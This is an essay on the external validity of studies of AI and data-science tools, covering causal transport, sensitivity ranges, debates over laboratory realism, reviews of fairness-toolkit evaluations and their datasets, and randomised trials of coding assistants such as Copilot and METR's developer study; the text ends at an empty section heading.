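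Few people choosing software have the knowledge these diagrams require, and a wrong diagram gives a wrong answer. But drawing one makes the analyst commit to specific assumptions. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that listing threats to validity makes an author look prudent, while stating the assumptions that would justify using a result invites attack, so researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private." A manager can do little with a warning that results may not generalise, but can check the assumption that the bank's experts should react like those in the study by asking a few of the bank's experts to try the tool.

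### What reweighting cannot repair

If the researchers recruited only novices, the formula is missing the effect on experts. In the workplace with 25% novices and 75% experts, the novices contribute a saving of 7.5 percentage points. If the effect on experts could be anywhere from a 50% loss to a 30% saving, the overall effect lies between a 30% loss and a 30% saving. If the manager has good reason to think that experts lose at most 10%, the range narrows to between zero and a 30% saving. The narrowing comes entirely from the manager's assumption, because the study included no experts.

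A different problem arises when a study leaves out a step in the work. Suppose drafting a report takes ten hours and the tool saves 2.2 of them, as in the study. At the workplace, a colleague then reviews each report, which takes four hours for a draft written without the tool. If a draft written with the tool takes six hours to review, the total saving shrinks to 0.2 hours out of 14, or just over 1%. If it takes seven, the team loses time. No participant in the study had a reviewer, so giving some participants more weight can't correct the result. If some participants had worked with reviewers, the researchers could have measured the effect for them separately.

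Review can also become a bottleneck when more people use the tool. A reviewer may keep up with drafts from ten people in a trial but fall behind when 200 people start producing them faster. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a network of researchers who study governance, makes a similar point about labour markets. If there are too few skilled jobs, skilled workers may have to stay in their old jobs. Results can therefore differ between places even when the people there have the same measured characteristics.

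*A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) addresses features of a whole site rather than of the individuals in it. It uses experiments with microcredit (small loans to poor households) in six countries to predict the effect on household revenues in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Interest rates, loan sizes and promotion differed between countries, and the analysis for Bosnia uses nine terms to describe such differences. Six countries allow at most five independent comparisons, too few to estimate nine terms separately. Recruiting more households in each country would make each country's result more precise but would not add a comparison between countries. Similarly, enrolling a thousand more analysts in a trial at one company would not show the effect of a review step that the company doesn't have.

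Boyarsky and colleagues respond by calculating a range of possible effects instead of a single estimate. In an example modelled on one of theirs, a tool saves 22% at a company with no review step and no fixed deadlines, and 10% at a company with both. The two features together therefore reduce the saving by 12 percentage points. A third company has a review step but no fixed deadlines. If review accounts for the whole difference, this company will save 10%, and if deadlines do, it will save 22%. The true saving could also lie outside that range, because one feature might increase it while the other reduces it by more than 12 points.

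Suppose the third company assumes that neither feature changes the saving by more than 10 points. Deadlines can then account for at most 10 of the 12 points, so review must account for at least 2, and the saving lies between 12% and 20%. The data can sometimes show that an assumption is wrong. A limit of 5 points, for example, would be impossible here, because two features that each change the saving by at most 5 points cannot together change it by 12. Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how each changes the range. Their approach assumes, without testing it, that the effects of site features add up as the model specifies. The calculation above would not hold if, for instance, review mattered only when a deadline was close.

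### Why realism is neither necessary nor sufficient

A difference between a study and a workplace matters only if it changes the tool's effect. Suppose the office is noisier than the laboratory, and noise makes every task take 20% longer with or without the tool. A task that takes ten hours without the tool and 7.8 with it in the laboratory takes 12 and 9.36 hours in the office, so the tool still saves 22%. If noise instead adds an hour to every task, the tool still saves 2.2 hours, which is 20% of the 11 hours the task now takes without it. In both cases, the laboratory's estimate of the percentage saved is close to right for the office. A less obvious difference, such as who reviews the draft, can change the effect much more.

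In *External Validity*'s terms, the question is whether a square points at the outcome, and researchers can't settle that by making a room lifelike. Lew, Nguyen and colleagues (2011) reach a similar view from research on human-computer interaction in *Of Course I Wouldn't Do That in Real Life*. They imagine a phone game whose monsters suit the player's location, so that a squirrel-like monster appears in a park. Researchers test it in a laboratory made up to look like a park and a department store. Players may well find the feature dull there but enjoy it in an actual city. The lack of realism does change the effect in this case, because the fake park makes the location feature less fun but matters much less for the comparison game, where monsters appear at random.

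Their example of the opposite case is a highly realistic experiment on free shipping, in which people shop for themselves in real online shops. If the researchers run it just before Christmas, when people are sending presents to many households, free shipping will increase sales by more than it would in March. Realism therefore doesn't guarantee that a result will carry over. A trial of an AI tool in a working accounts department could mislead in the same way if it took place in the last week of the tax year.

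Realism isn't always necessary. Lew and colleagues cite a test of a mobile medical device in which a laboratory decorated like a hospital exposed more of the important usability problems than a real hospital did. In real settings, participants get interrupted and may drop out, and it is harder to record what they do. Berman and colleagues give the example of a study in a working classroom, which is very lifelike but may lose internal validity when pupils change classes or leave halfway through. A study must establish that the tool had an effect where researchers tested it before anyone can generalize that effect to other settings.

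In *External Validity Is More Than Skin Deep* (1982), Leonard Berkowitz and Edward Donnerstein defended laboratory experiments on aggression. They argued that the meaning participants give to the situation and to their own actions matters more than whether the experiment looks like everyday life. Participants might show ordinary caution with an invented loan application on a plain web page if they think about it as a loan officer would, but not with a real application in a real office if they know the loan was settled years ago. Researchers can't easily see which meaning a participant has in mind, though, and Berkowitz and Donnerstein accepted that whether a laboratory result carries over is an empirical question.

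### Mook's defence of artificial studies

In 1983 the psychologist Douglas Mook published "In Defense of External Invalidity", which argues that many experimenters accused of failing to generalise never meant to. They may want to know whether something can happen, even if it rarely does. Or they may create unusual conditions to test a theory's prediction about how people will behave in them. Mook adds that when researchers do generalise, an artificial setting can strengthen their case. The fairness mistake in the study by Deng and colleagues is an example, since practitioners made it even under easy conditions.

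Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, thinks that this defence concedes too much, because testing a theory may require an artificial observation. Someone who finds a road wet may suppose that it rained. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree are good evidence of rain, although a leaf is nothing like a road. Wet streets in a nearby town are much more like the road but are weaker evidence, because somebody could have washed them too. A test that closely resembles the thing to be explained may therefore not distinguish between explanations.

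Some studies of AI tools fit this defence well. Morabito and colleagues' experiment on descriptions of language models refutes the assumption that ratings reflect only quality, and it did not need a representative sample of buyers to do so.

The defence fails when an author also claims that a tool will help people at work. Chow contrasts experiments that test a theory with what he calls the agricultural model, in which a researcher spreads a fertiliser on some plots to find out whether farmers should use it on their fields. Because farmers would use the same fertiliser that was tested, the researcher needs to know how it performs in other soils. Evaluations of tools nearly always follow this model. People test a fairness toolkit on invented data to find out whether to use it, not to test what a theory of the mind predicts.

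Chow holds that a new situation is a reason to doubt a theory only if something about the situation seems incompatible with the theory, not merely because it is different. Applying this rule to tools requires a theory good enough to predict which conditions matter. Folkman's team had no such theory of Endostatin, and suppliers of AI tools usually don't have one for their products either. A buyer who can't think why a result would fail at the bank may just not know enough about the tool.

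*Unjustified Generalization* (Inbar, 2020) describes what happens when researchers forget the limits of the defence. Its main example is stereotype threat, the idea that people from a negatively stereotyped group do worse on a test because they are anxious about confirming the stereotype. Hundreds of laboratory experiments appeared to support it. Inbar points out that even a large, perfectly repeatable laboratory effect could not show how much of the gap in actual test scores stereotype threat explains. The more closely studies resembled high-stakes testing, the smaller the effect seemed to be. He argues that by then the many laboratory successes had made researchers reluctant to accept negative results from the field.

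He also warns that a skilled experimenter who controls every part of a study can usually find conditions in which a plausible effect appears. A developer who picks the tasks for a tool's evaluation has the same freedom. If the tool saves 30% of the time spent on tasks chosen to suit it, the developer has shown that it can save time, but such tasks may make up very little of a department's week.

The possibility of harm can be reason enough to act. If an experiment shows that a diagnostic aid can lead an experienced doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis, a hospital should start looking for such cases before anyone knows how common they are. The experiment also disproves any claim that this never happens.

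### Direction and size

Many claims about tools are stronger than "it can help" but weaker than "it will save you 22%". An author may claim, for example, that a tool helps on average without saying by how much. Claiming that a tool helps generally requires weaker assumptions than claiming how much it helps. If the imaginary tool saved novices 30% and experts 5%, any mix of the two groups would save between 5% and 30%. A manager could then be confident that the tool would help without knowing how many of the staff were novices, as long as each group reacted as it had in the study.

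The tool in the original example slows experts down, so even the direction of its average effect depends on the mix of novices and experts. If novices make up less than a quarter of the staff, the average effect is a loss. A positive average in a study is therefore fairly weak evidence of a positive effect elsewhere. The evidence is much stronger if the effect is positive in each group separately, and stronger still if it is positive in several different settings. Researchers can plan for this by choosing some workplaces that should suit the tool better than the target setting and others that should suit it worse. If the tool helps in all of them, it probably helps in the target too, unless the target lies outside the range they covered.

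If the company with reviews but no fixed deadlines accepts the limit of 10 points, it knows that the tool will save time, but not whether the saving will be nearer 12% or 20%. Without that limit, it cannot tell whether the tool will speed up its work or slow it down.

Buyers often need to know the size of an effect as well as its direction. If a bank spends as much on licences and training as it pays for 8% of its analysts' time, a tool that saves 5% of that time loses money, even though it does save time. Size also matters when choosing between two tools that both help. Direction can be enough to reject a tool. If a tool slows people down in every group and workplace where anyone has tried it, a manager can turn it down without working out the exact loss.

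## What "real world" means in studies of data-science tools

Studies of responsible-AI tools, such as fairness toolkits, often describe a task or a participant as "real world" without saying what they left out. A manager at a bank can't judge whether an unreported difference between the study and the bank matters.

Berman and colleagues documented this habit by analysing 37 publications about 27 such tools. Between October and December 2022, they collected 243 tools from earlier reviews and a keyword search of computing research. They removed 98, including 35 low-level formulas that practitioners could not use directly and 17 sets of general principles. From the remaining 145, they chose 27 that varied in type, creator and stage of development. Companies had created 15 of the 27. Ten of the 27 were software toolkits, including Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. One of the 37 publications is the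 study in which Deng and colleagues watched practitioners explore both toolkits.

Because Berman and colleagues chose the tools for variety, their counts apply to these 37 publications and do not estimate how common each practice is across the field. The search covered only publications in English, and some companies may have run evaluations they never published. The search also ended within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so the counts describe practice before most data scientists had worked with a chatbot.

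### What the evaluations tested

The table shows the methods that Berman and colleagues list. One publication can appear in several rows.

| Method | Publications |
|---|---|
| Workshop | 9 |
| Worked example | 7 |
| Survey after another activity | 7 |
| Illustrative case study | 4 |
| Think-aloud interview | 3 |
| Developers' own experience | 3 |
| Separate survey | 3 |
| Contextual inquiry (watching and questioning people as they work) | 2 |
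| Focus group | 2 |
| Other interviews | 2 |

Thirteen of the 37 publications appear only under worked examples, illustrative case studies or developers' own experience. These methods can show what a tool does, but they need not involve anyone outside the team that built it. The list has no category for randomised experiments. It also omits interview studies that the paper mentions elsewhere, so the counts are only a rough guide.

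Four publications discuss effectiveness directly. Two report the "initial effectiveness" of their materials, one in a classroom and the other in pilot workshops. Another credits a workshop game with "societal impact" because it helps people explore ethical questions. The last mainly argues that usability measures capture only part of what makes a project succeed. None of the four evaluates a software toolkit of the kind the bank is considering. A separate evaluation of such a toolkit compared participants' willingness to deploy a model before and after a fairness analysis, which is closer to the manager's question than whether the code ran. But the scenario was invented, and it is easier to change people's willingness to deploy a model than to change the model.

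Usability can also conflict with effectiveness. Many of these tools are meant to make practitioners stop and reconsider how they work, yet their designers also want them to fit into existing workflows with little or no extra code. A template with awkward questions about where the data came from will probably annoy a busy team, and a usability study would count that against it. One of the 37 publications recognises this trade-off. It compares an automated tool with an interactive one and warns that automation may save people time but leave them understanding less.

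### People from the authors' own networks

According to Berman and colleagues, researchers who want a realistic evaluation take participants, tasks and settings from practice. These researchers usually count participants as "real-world" users based on a job title, team membership, a degree or experience with some technology. They found many participants through their own contacts, their contacts' contacts and online forums. In four of the publications, every participant worked at the large technology firm that employed the authors. Four focused on computer-science students.

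People who agree to help a colleague test a fairness tool probably care more about fairness than most of their co-workers do. Berman and colleagues warn that this self-selection can make a tool look more effective than it is. The bias matters less when the study finds a fault, since a toolkit that confuses enthusiasts will probably confuse everyone else too.

Recruiting from one large firm causes a different problem. The participants share software and review procedures, and they may be able to ask a specialist team about fairness, which a small lender may not have. If the toolkit helps only when a specialist explains its results, a study at the large firm could make it seem to work without one. Readers can't tell from job titles or the number of participants whether such help was available.

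The 37 publications also report little about participants apart from their work. Only one gives their demographic background. Another explains that this information was not collected because the questions might have influenced what participants said.

### COMPAS, German Credit and Adult Census

Researchers often use public datasets for study tasks. Nine of the 37 publications use at least one of the same three datasets, and a paper on AI Fairness 360 uses all three. These datasets are free and raise no confidentiality problems, and sharing them makes tools easier to compare. However, they have serious faults as substitutes for a current credit or court system.

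COMPAS is a commercial score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica published the dataset in 2016. It covers people in Broward County, Florida, who received a score in 2013 or 2014, and records whether the police arrested them again within two years. Arrests are an imperfect measure of offending because, if the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour. A participant could therefore use a toolkit to equalise a model's error rates across groups on these records, and the model could still predict crime less accurately for one group than for the other.

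The German Credit data describe 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made in the 1970s. They exclude the applicants the bank turned down, whom a lender worried about discrimination would most want to know about. The documentation that most users relied on also contains a mistake. The statistician Ulrike Grömping showed in 2019 that a single code covers both single men and women who are not single, so the data don't identify everyone's sex. An exercise that asks participants to compare the bank's treatment of men and women may therefore have no correct answer.

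The Adult Census data come from the 1994 US census, and the usual task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Berman and colleagues found researchers using these data in scenarios about loans and creditworthiness, although they include no loans. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women earned more than $50,000. A model that answers "no" for every woman is correct for about 89% of them, so a participant who checks only accuracy could think it treats women very well. A lower cutoff would change both percentages and might change the gap between them, so part of the unfairness participants measure depends on the $50,000 figure, which somebody chose decades ago.

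These faults matter little if the researcher wants to know whether a newcomer can load data and read a chart, but much more if the claim is that a toolkit helps people recognise and correct unfairness. At the bank, that work includes asking what the records measure and who is missing from them. Researchers who hand out a familiar dataset with a ready-made question usually remove that part of the work, and a participant who raised such doubts anyway might run out of time.

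### One person at a notebook

Participants in these studies often work alone in a notebook on a computer. Researchers evaluating InterpretML, a Microsoft toolkit for explaining what models do, "tried to put data scientists in a realistic setting" by giving each of them a notebook and the 1994 census data, but admitted that they could not be certain this was enough. Notebooks are a sensible choice because many data scientists work in them, but the people who develop AI systems mostly work in teams.

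Another study tried to restore the team setting by asking each participant to act as a team's decision-maker. Participants read a notebook of analysis that a teammate had supposedly written, then decided whether to deploy the model. This made the study manageable, but nobody could object to the decision or raise a release deadline. Berman and colleagues give the example of a practitioner who easily completes a documentation template during a study but can't get a manager to allow time for it at work.

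Participants usually also learned the tool alone, from documentation, a tutorial or a worked example, whereas at work colleagues might have explained it to them. Solo sessions can make a tool look worse than it would at work, because participants can't ask colleagues for help, or better, because no colleague is there to refuse it. When participants misused a tool, researchers tended to blame its design rather than the lack of support, which may be unfair. Some researchers had planned studies with more social interaction but had to change them because of COVID-19 restrictions. A few evaluations did use workshops or have people work with the tool for several weeks.

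### Which world?

Berman and colleagues object to the phrase "real world" because it suggests that everybody shares one world. They think that in the studies they reviewed, it mostly meant the world of AI practitioners in rich Western countries. A reader in another country, or at a much smaller company, can't tell from the phrase whether it covers their own workplace. Holleman and colleagues raised a similar objection to its use in psychology.

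Every study has to select, so using one task and one dataset is not a fault in itself. No experiment can include every country, every size of company and every kind of deadline. The objection is mainly to how researchers describe their selection. "Eleven practitioners, each working alone for an hour on school records" describes the same selection as "practitioners on a real-world task" and is only a few words longer. Authors can't list everything that a one-hour session leaves out, but they can report the differences that might change the result. They may guess wrongly about which ones those are, but readers who have the details can correct the guess.

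The cultural part of the objection has less direct evidence. Berman and colleagues cite researchers who argue that Western ideas of algorithmic fairness may not suit other countries, including India. This is a good reason to expect that a fairness toolkit might work differently there. Their own review can't show whether it does, because it covers only English-language publications, and these rarely mention the cultural background of a tool's creators. The practical point doesn't depend on culture, though, since two banks on the same street may differ in whether a data scientist can delay a release.

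Researchers can also choose sensible tasks and participants but generalize too far from the results. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared several styles of chatbot by having 85 participants at European universities use them to learn an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. These tasks represent fairly well what students do with chatbots. People felt they understood a lot after using the ordinary chatbot, although they had learned the least with it. The paper then offers its findings as a blueprint for tools in fast-paced professional work. Professionals often need a finished report more than an understanding of a new concept, so a chatbot that makes people think harder could have quite different benefits and drawbacks for them. Because the title refers to "knowledge work", a reader may not notice that the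 study was about students.

### Studies of AI assistants for data analysis

AI assistants that write and run analysis code have become much more capable since 2022, and researchers have had to reconsider what counts as a realistic task. Many systems and tests cover only the middle of a project. Rahman, Islam and Joty (2025), in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*, mapped 45 systems onto six stages of data-science work. Most of the systems concentrate on exploring data, drawing charts and building models, and neglect understanding the business problem and maintaining the finished model. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), a survey of ways to evaluate such assistants, found that most evaluations test a small subset of data-science activities.

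Gu, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?*, studied what advice analysts would welcome from an assistant that helps plan an analysis as well as write its code. Thirteen people spent about 75 minutes investigating whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. A researcher in another room chose suggestions from a prepared list or wrote them with ChatGPT, and these appeared beside the participants' notebooks as if they came from an AI system. This method is called Wizard of Oz.

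The paper calls its scenario "realistic" and its participants "practicing data analysts". Nine of the 13 participants were master's or doctoral students, and one gave data scientist as an occupation. Calling them practicing analysts isn't false, since students do analyse data and all the participants rated their own programming and statistics at least four out of five, but it would mislead a reader who pictured company employees.

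Participants adopted 47 of the 91 planning suggestions that they could have built into their notebooks. This figure depends heavily on the hidden researcher, who chose when to make each suggestion and sometimes corrected what ChatGPT had written. An assistant on sale at the time would probably have done worse. One from late 2026 might do as well or better, but the study can't establish that. Its findings about what kind of advice people want, and when, depend less on the quality of one system.

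The choice of football also limits the study. Gu and colleagues chose it partly because most people know something about the game, which kept differences in subject knowledge small. But they found that an analyst's knowledge of statistics and of the subject affected which suggestions seemed helpful. This effect could well be larger at work, where an analyst may know far more or far less about the subject than the assistant does. The researchers also told participants that a football league would act on the results but that finishing the analysis didn't matter, whereas an employer would normally care about both the results and whether the analysis gets finished.

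For *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024) first studied 15 people from their own research institute who regularly analysed data. Each spent about an hour using ChatGPT on one of four set tasks, such as cleaning data or training a model. Participants had trouble checking and directing the AI, so the researchers built two new interfaces that divide an analysis into parts the user can edit. In an experiment with 18 people, participants felt more in control with these than with an ordinary chat interface, but they were no more successful and no faster. Reporting only the greater sense of control could lead a buyer to expect better analyses.

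Some studies still use one-hour sessions with set tasks. In the first study behind *MUSE* (2026), a system for understanding and steering AI agents in data science, researchers gave participants two "representative" tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. The tasks were to predict house prices in California and how much share prices would fluctuate. Participants worked with two AI systems while thinking aloud, then answered interview questions. The whole session took about 60 minutes, which left less than half an hour for each task. This may be enough to collect complaints about the two systems, which was the study's purpose. But Kaggle usually supplies the question, the data and the measure of success. Published solutions to such tasks may also be in the AI's training data, which is much less likely for tasks that use a bank's private records.

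*From Overload to Insights* (Fuchs, Gelisio and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary work. The researchers built an AI agent for European XFEL, a facility near Hamburg where visiting scientists study matter with X-ray pulses and may then spend months analysing the data. Thirteen people each brought their own problem to a one-hour session, and the agent ran its code on the facility's computing cluster. These sessions exposed faults that a Kaggle task would probably have hidden. The agent tried to test its code in a separate workspace that had no access to the facility's data, and the researchers had to instruct it to use the cluster instead. With smaller language models, it sometimes failed to use the facility's code libraries.

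The participants were less realistic than the problems. Organisational restrictions kept visiting scientists out of the study, so staff took their place. Two doctoral students came closest to being novice visitors. Two other participants were managers who had helped design the research and became co-authors of the paper. The researchers also kept improving the agent during and after the sessions, for example by adding documentation that suited a participant's problem. Participants therefore tested slightly different versions of it, and a visitor working alone at night would have no researcher to add missing documentation.

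| | Gu and colleagues | Kazemitabaar and colleagues, first study | Fuchs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13 analysts, nine of them students | 15 regular analysts from the authors' institute | 13 staff in place of visiting scientists |
| Problem | The researchers' choice | The researchers' choice | The participant's own |
| AI | A hidden person with ChatGPT | ChatGPT with a public plug-in | A prototype that changed between sessions |
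| Workspace | A notebook in the participant's preferred language, on a laboratory computer | An online notebook | A notebook connected to the facility's cluster |
| Length | About two hours, including 75 minutes on the task | About an hour | An hour |

Fuchs and colleagues report these substitutions openly, so readers can weigh each finding separately. The participants liked the agent, but that is weak evidence about visitors, especially as some participants had a stake in the project. The failures on the cluster are much better evidence, because visitors would use the same cluster. None of the three studies followed an analysis until a colleague accepted it or sent it back.

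Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *More Than "Means to an End"*, criticise earlier studies of how novices and scientists use such tools for relying on simple, predefined tasks or on what people said about their own use. Their account of a medical project shows what a predefined task can miss. A team was using an AI system to find signs of traumatic brain injury in doctors' notes, so that a model could help decide which patients needed a diagnostic test. One of the strongest signs was a mention of a brain bleed, but the team realised that this information became available only after the test and so couldn't help decide who needed it. They removed the affected cases and started again.

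The team later found that the model scored 0.93 at one hospital site and 0.71 at another, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They then changed what the model was optimising so that it would serve both sites more equally. The account comes from people who worked on the system and includes no comparison group, so it can't show that the system leads to better models. But much of the team's work was changing the problem, which participants can't do if the researcher has already chosen the question and cleaned the data.

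### What later reviews counted

Individual studies can't show how widespread these mismatches are. Three reviews from 2025 and 2026 give some idea for neighbouring fields, but none updates the figures for responsible-AI tools.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) examined 22 experiments on whether people accept an AI system's good advice and reject its bad advice. The experiments averaged about 309 participants, so small samples were not the main problem. Twenty of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay. About 45% gave participants tasks unrelated to their expertise, and seven simulated the AI. Only about half of the papers acknowledged the limits of using lay people and unfamiliar tasks.

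The figure of 20 out of 22 somewhat overstates the mismatch, since lay people are the right participants for some tools. The 45% is more worrying. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people without expertise rely more on AI, particularly for complex tasks, and that people are less likely to accept wrong advice when they would lose something by a mistake. A crowd worker who judges an unfamiliar loan application for a few cents may therefore follow bad advice that a loan officer would reject. A loan officer who has to clear 60 applications by the evening might follow it too, and these experiments would not reveal that either. Simulating the AI seems a smaller problem, because it lets the researcher control when the advice is wrong.

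Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their output. They criticise the studies for describing tasks poorly and without context, and for testing too little with the intended users. They suspect that these flaws help explain why results in the field conflict. For example, some studies found that people trusted a system more when it also showed evidence against its own recommendation, while others found that this only gave people more work.

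Differences in expertise could explain part of the conflict. A doctor who can choose a treatment from the raw patient data needs an explanation of a single recommendation less than a novice does. If one study recruits doctors and another novices, both results may be correct for their own participants. To confirm this, researchers would have to give experts and novices the same task and explanations, because differences between the systems could also produce conflicting results.

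*Chasing Meaning and/or Insight?* (Benito-Santos, Windhager and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 171 studies of visualisation tools for the humanities, such as software for exploring patterns in literary texts, and counted intended users and actual participants separately. Of these tools, 87% were for experts. The studies reported testing 31% of the expert tools with experts and 8% with students or lay people. For the remaining 61%, they did not specify. The true share tested with experts could therefore be anywhere from 31% to 92%. The survey had already excluded papers with too little detail about their evaluation, so reporting in the field as a whole is probably worse.

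The mismatch is clearer for tools meant for the public, which made up 28% of the total (some tools had more than one audience). About half of these studies also did not specify their participants, but 26% reported testing with experts and only 13% with lay people. A historian can probably tell whether an online exhibition is accurate, but is a poor substitute for a visitor who has never heard of the period.

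## Coding assistants on set tasks and in ordinary work

Programming studies offer a way to test whether mismatches change a study's result, which counting them can't show. Researchers have tried similar AI tools on set exercises, inside companies and on developers' own projects. In one study, developers using AI finished a task in less than half the time, and in another they took about a fifth longer.

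### One exercise in 2022

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as a programmer typed. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelancers, mostly from India and Pakistan, and gave Copilot to 45 of them at random. Everyone had to write a toy HTTP server, a program that returns a web page on request. The server didn't have to handle network traffic, and participants could see the twelve automatic tests it had to pass. They earned $160 for finishing within half an hour and $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

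Thirty-five people in each group finished the task. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes for those without it. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 21% to 89%.

This is good evidence that Copilot helped with this exercise. But participants started from an almost empty project, and no colleague had to approve or maintain what they wrote. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that they had not studied code quality or work on large shared projects. They also speculated about how a 55.8% productivity increase among the 4.6 million Americans in computer and mathematical jobs would affect GDP. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, found no productivity figure repeated more often than 55.8% in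 the literature it covers.

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder exercise, in which 96 Google engineers were given a complex task of the kind a large company might need in the summer of 2024. Three AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. The researchers warned that the figure might not hold for other or later tools. Both experiments also sampled dozens of people but only one task, which is the weakness Brunswik complained about.

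### Three companies try Copilot

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied developers doing their normal jobs. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot earlier than others, to help decide whether to adopt it. The main outcome was the number of completed pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that a colleague usually reviews before it is added.

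| | Microsoft | Accenture | Third company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1,746, mostly in the US | 320, in Southeast Asia | 3,054 |
| Period | September 2022 to April 2023 | July to December 2023 | September to October 2023 |
| Encouragement | Emails | Emails, training and managers | None beyond the invitation |
| Change in pull requests | +27% | +18% | +54% |
| Approximate 95% interval | +2% to +53% | −19% to +55% | −30% to +138% |

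Combining the three estimates gives an increase of 26%, with an interval of roughly 6% to 46%. More precise estimates get more weight, so Microsoft contributes about 64% of the result and the third company, which had the most developers, about 6%. The combined figure therefore mainly reflects what happened at Microsoft. The abstract of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* published in *Management Science* includes the warning that "results vary across experiments", which was not in the abstract of the 2025 draft.

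The 26% also applies only to developers who took up Copilot because of the offer. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, 8.5% of those with access signed up, and two reminders months later raised this to 42.5%. To estimate the effect on users, Cui and colleagues essentially divided the effect of the offer by the difference in use that it caused. For example, if an offer raises the share of users by 40 percentage points and average output by 10%, the effect on those users is 25%. A manager who buys licences for everyone and lets developers decide whether to use them can expect a gain closer to 10%, at least at first.

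Ordinary business disrupted the measurements. Microsoft ended its experiment early because developers in the comparison group wanted Copilot too. Accenture abandoned another trial after a layoff affected 42% of the participants. That trial's estimate of a 39% fall in pull requests is so imprecise that it could easily be due to chance. Including it lowers the combined estimate from a 26% increase to a 21% increase.

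The earlier 55.8% is a reduction in time per task, while the companies' 26% is an increase in tasks completed, so the two can't be compared directly, although *Vibe Coding* describes the second as roughly half the first. Cutting the time per task by 55.8% means completing 126% more tasks an hour. If the company developers' hours didn't change, their 26% gain is about a fifth of that. By the same conversion, the 21% time saving at Google equals about 27% more tasks an hour, which is close to the companies' result, but the intervals are so wide that the match may be due to chance.

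### Experienced developers on their own projects

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial that came closest to ordinary work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who already contributed to large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take. The researchers then decided randomly, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

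Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the 19% estimate adjusts for the fact that, judging by the developers' forecasts, the AI tasks were somewhat harder by chance. The developers had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. Peng and colleagues' freelancers underestimated their gain, guessing 35% when the measured gain was much larger, so people's impressions of their own speed can be wrong in either direction.

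The trial was realistic in most of the ways that the toy server task in the Copilot study was not. Developers worked on code they knew, and other contributors reviewed most of the results as usual. But Becker and colleagues paid the developers $150 an hour, asked them to record their screens and had them split up any task likely to take over two hours. One participant called the tasks the normal ones, "but sampled from the small end". The trial also left out design discussions and reviewing other people's code.

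The population was very narrow, however. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects contained over a million lines of code. One participant, Domenic Denicola, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser's engine in JavaScript, which has little in common with starting a small app from scratch.

The trial contains some evidence that this matters. AI slowed the developers more on the kinds of task they knew well. One developer, who had never used a certain feature of the version-control software, thought the task would have taken three hours longer without AI. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with the code and the size of the projects, and evidence against six. They couldn't tell about the other ten. They warned readers not to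 rely heavily on any one explanation, because splitting 246 tasks into subgroups leaves few in each.

### What METR said and what others reported

Becker and colleagues list conclusions that their evidence doesn't support. The study does not show that AI fails to speed up many or most software developers, or people in other fields. It also doesn't rule out gains for developers with much more AI experience, gains from better ways of using the same tools, or gains for the same developers with tools of the near future. Some of the 16 developers studied may have been faster with AI. The researchers thought that people new to a project, or building something small and new, might well see a large speedup.

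METR (2025) explained in a separate article how it chose the title of its main graph, which it expected to be all that many people would see. It considered "Developers Overestimate Speedup", because the evidence for that finding was stronger and the finding seemed more likely to hold elsewhere. But it decided that this title would play down a real result, so it chose to say that AI slowed developers down, and included the developers' experience, the size of the projects and the number of tasks in the title and subtitle. Elsewhere, METR called the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one specific setting.

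The trade publication InfoQ headlined its report on METR's study *AI Coding Tools Underperform in Field Study with Experienced Developers* (2025). The headline mentions the developers' experience but not their familiarity with the code or the size of the projects. The report's opening correctly identifies the tools and the open-source developers, but it presents the study as a challenge to "the widespread belief that AI tools accelerate software development", which goes further than METR did. A slowdown among 16 experts is compatible with a speedup for most other programmers, as METR notes first in its list of caveats. The report's summary of the numbers contains no errors, but a manager who read only the opening could reasonably decide against buying a tool for a team of newcomers.

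### The follow-up and the people who declined

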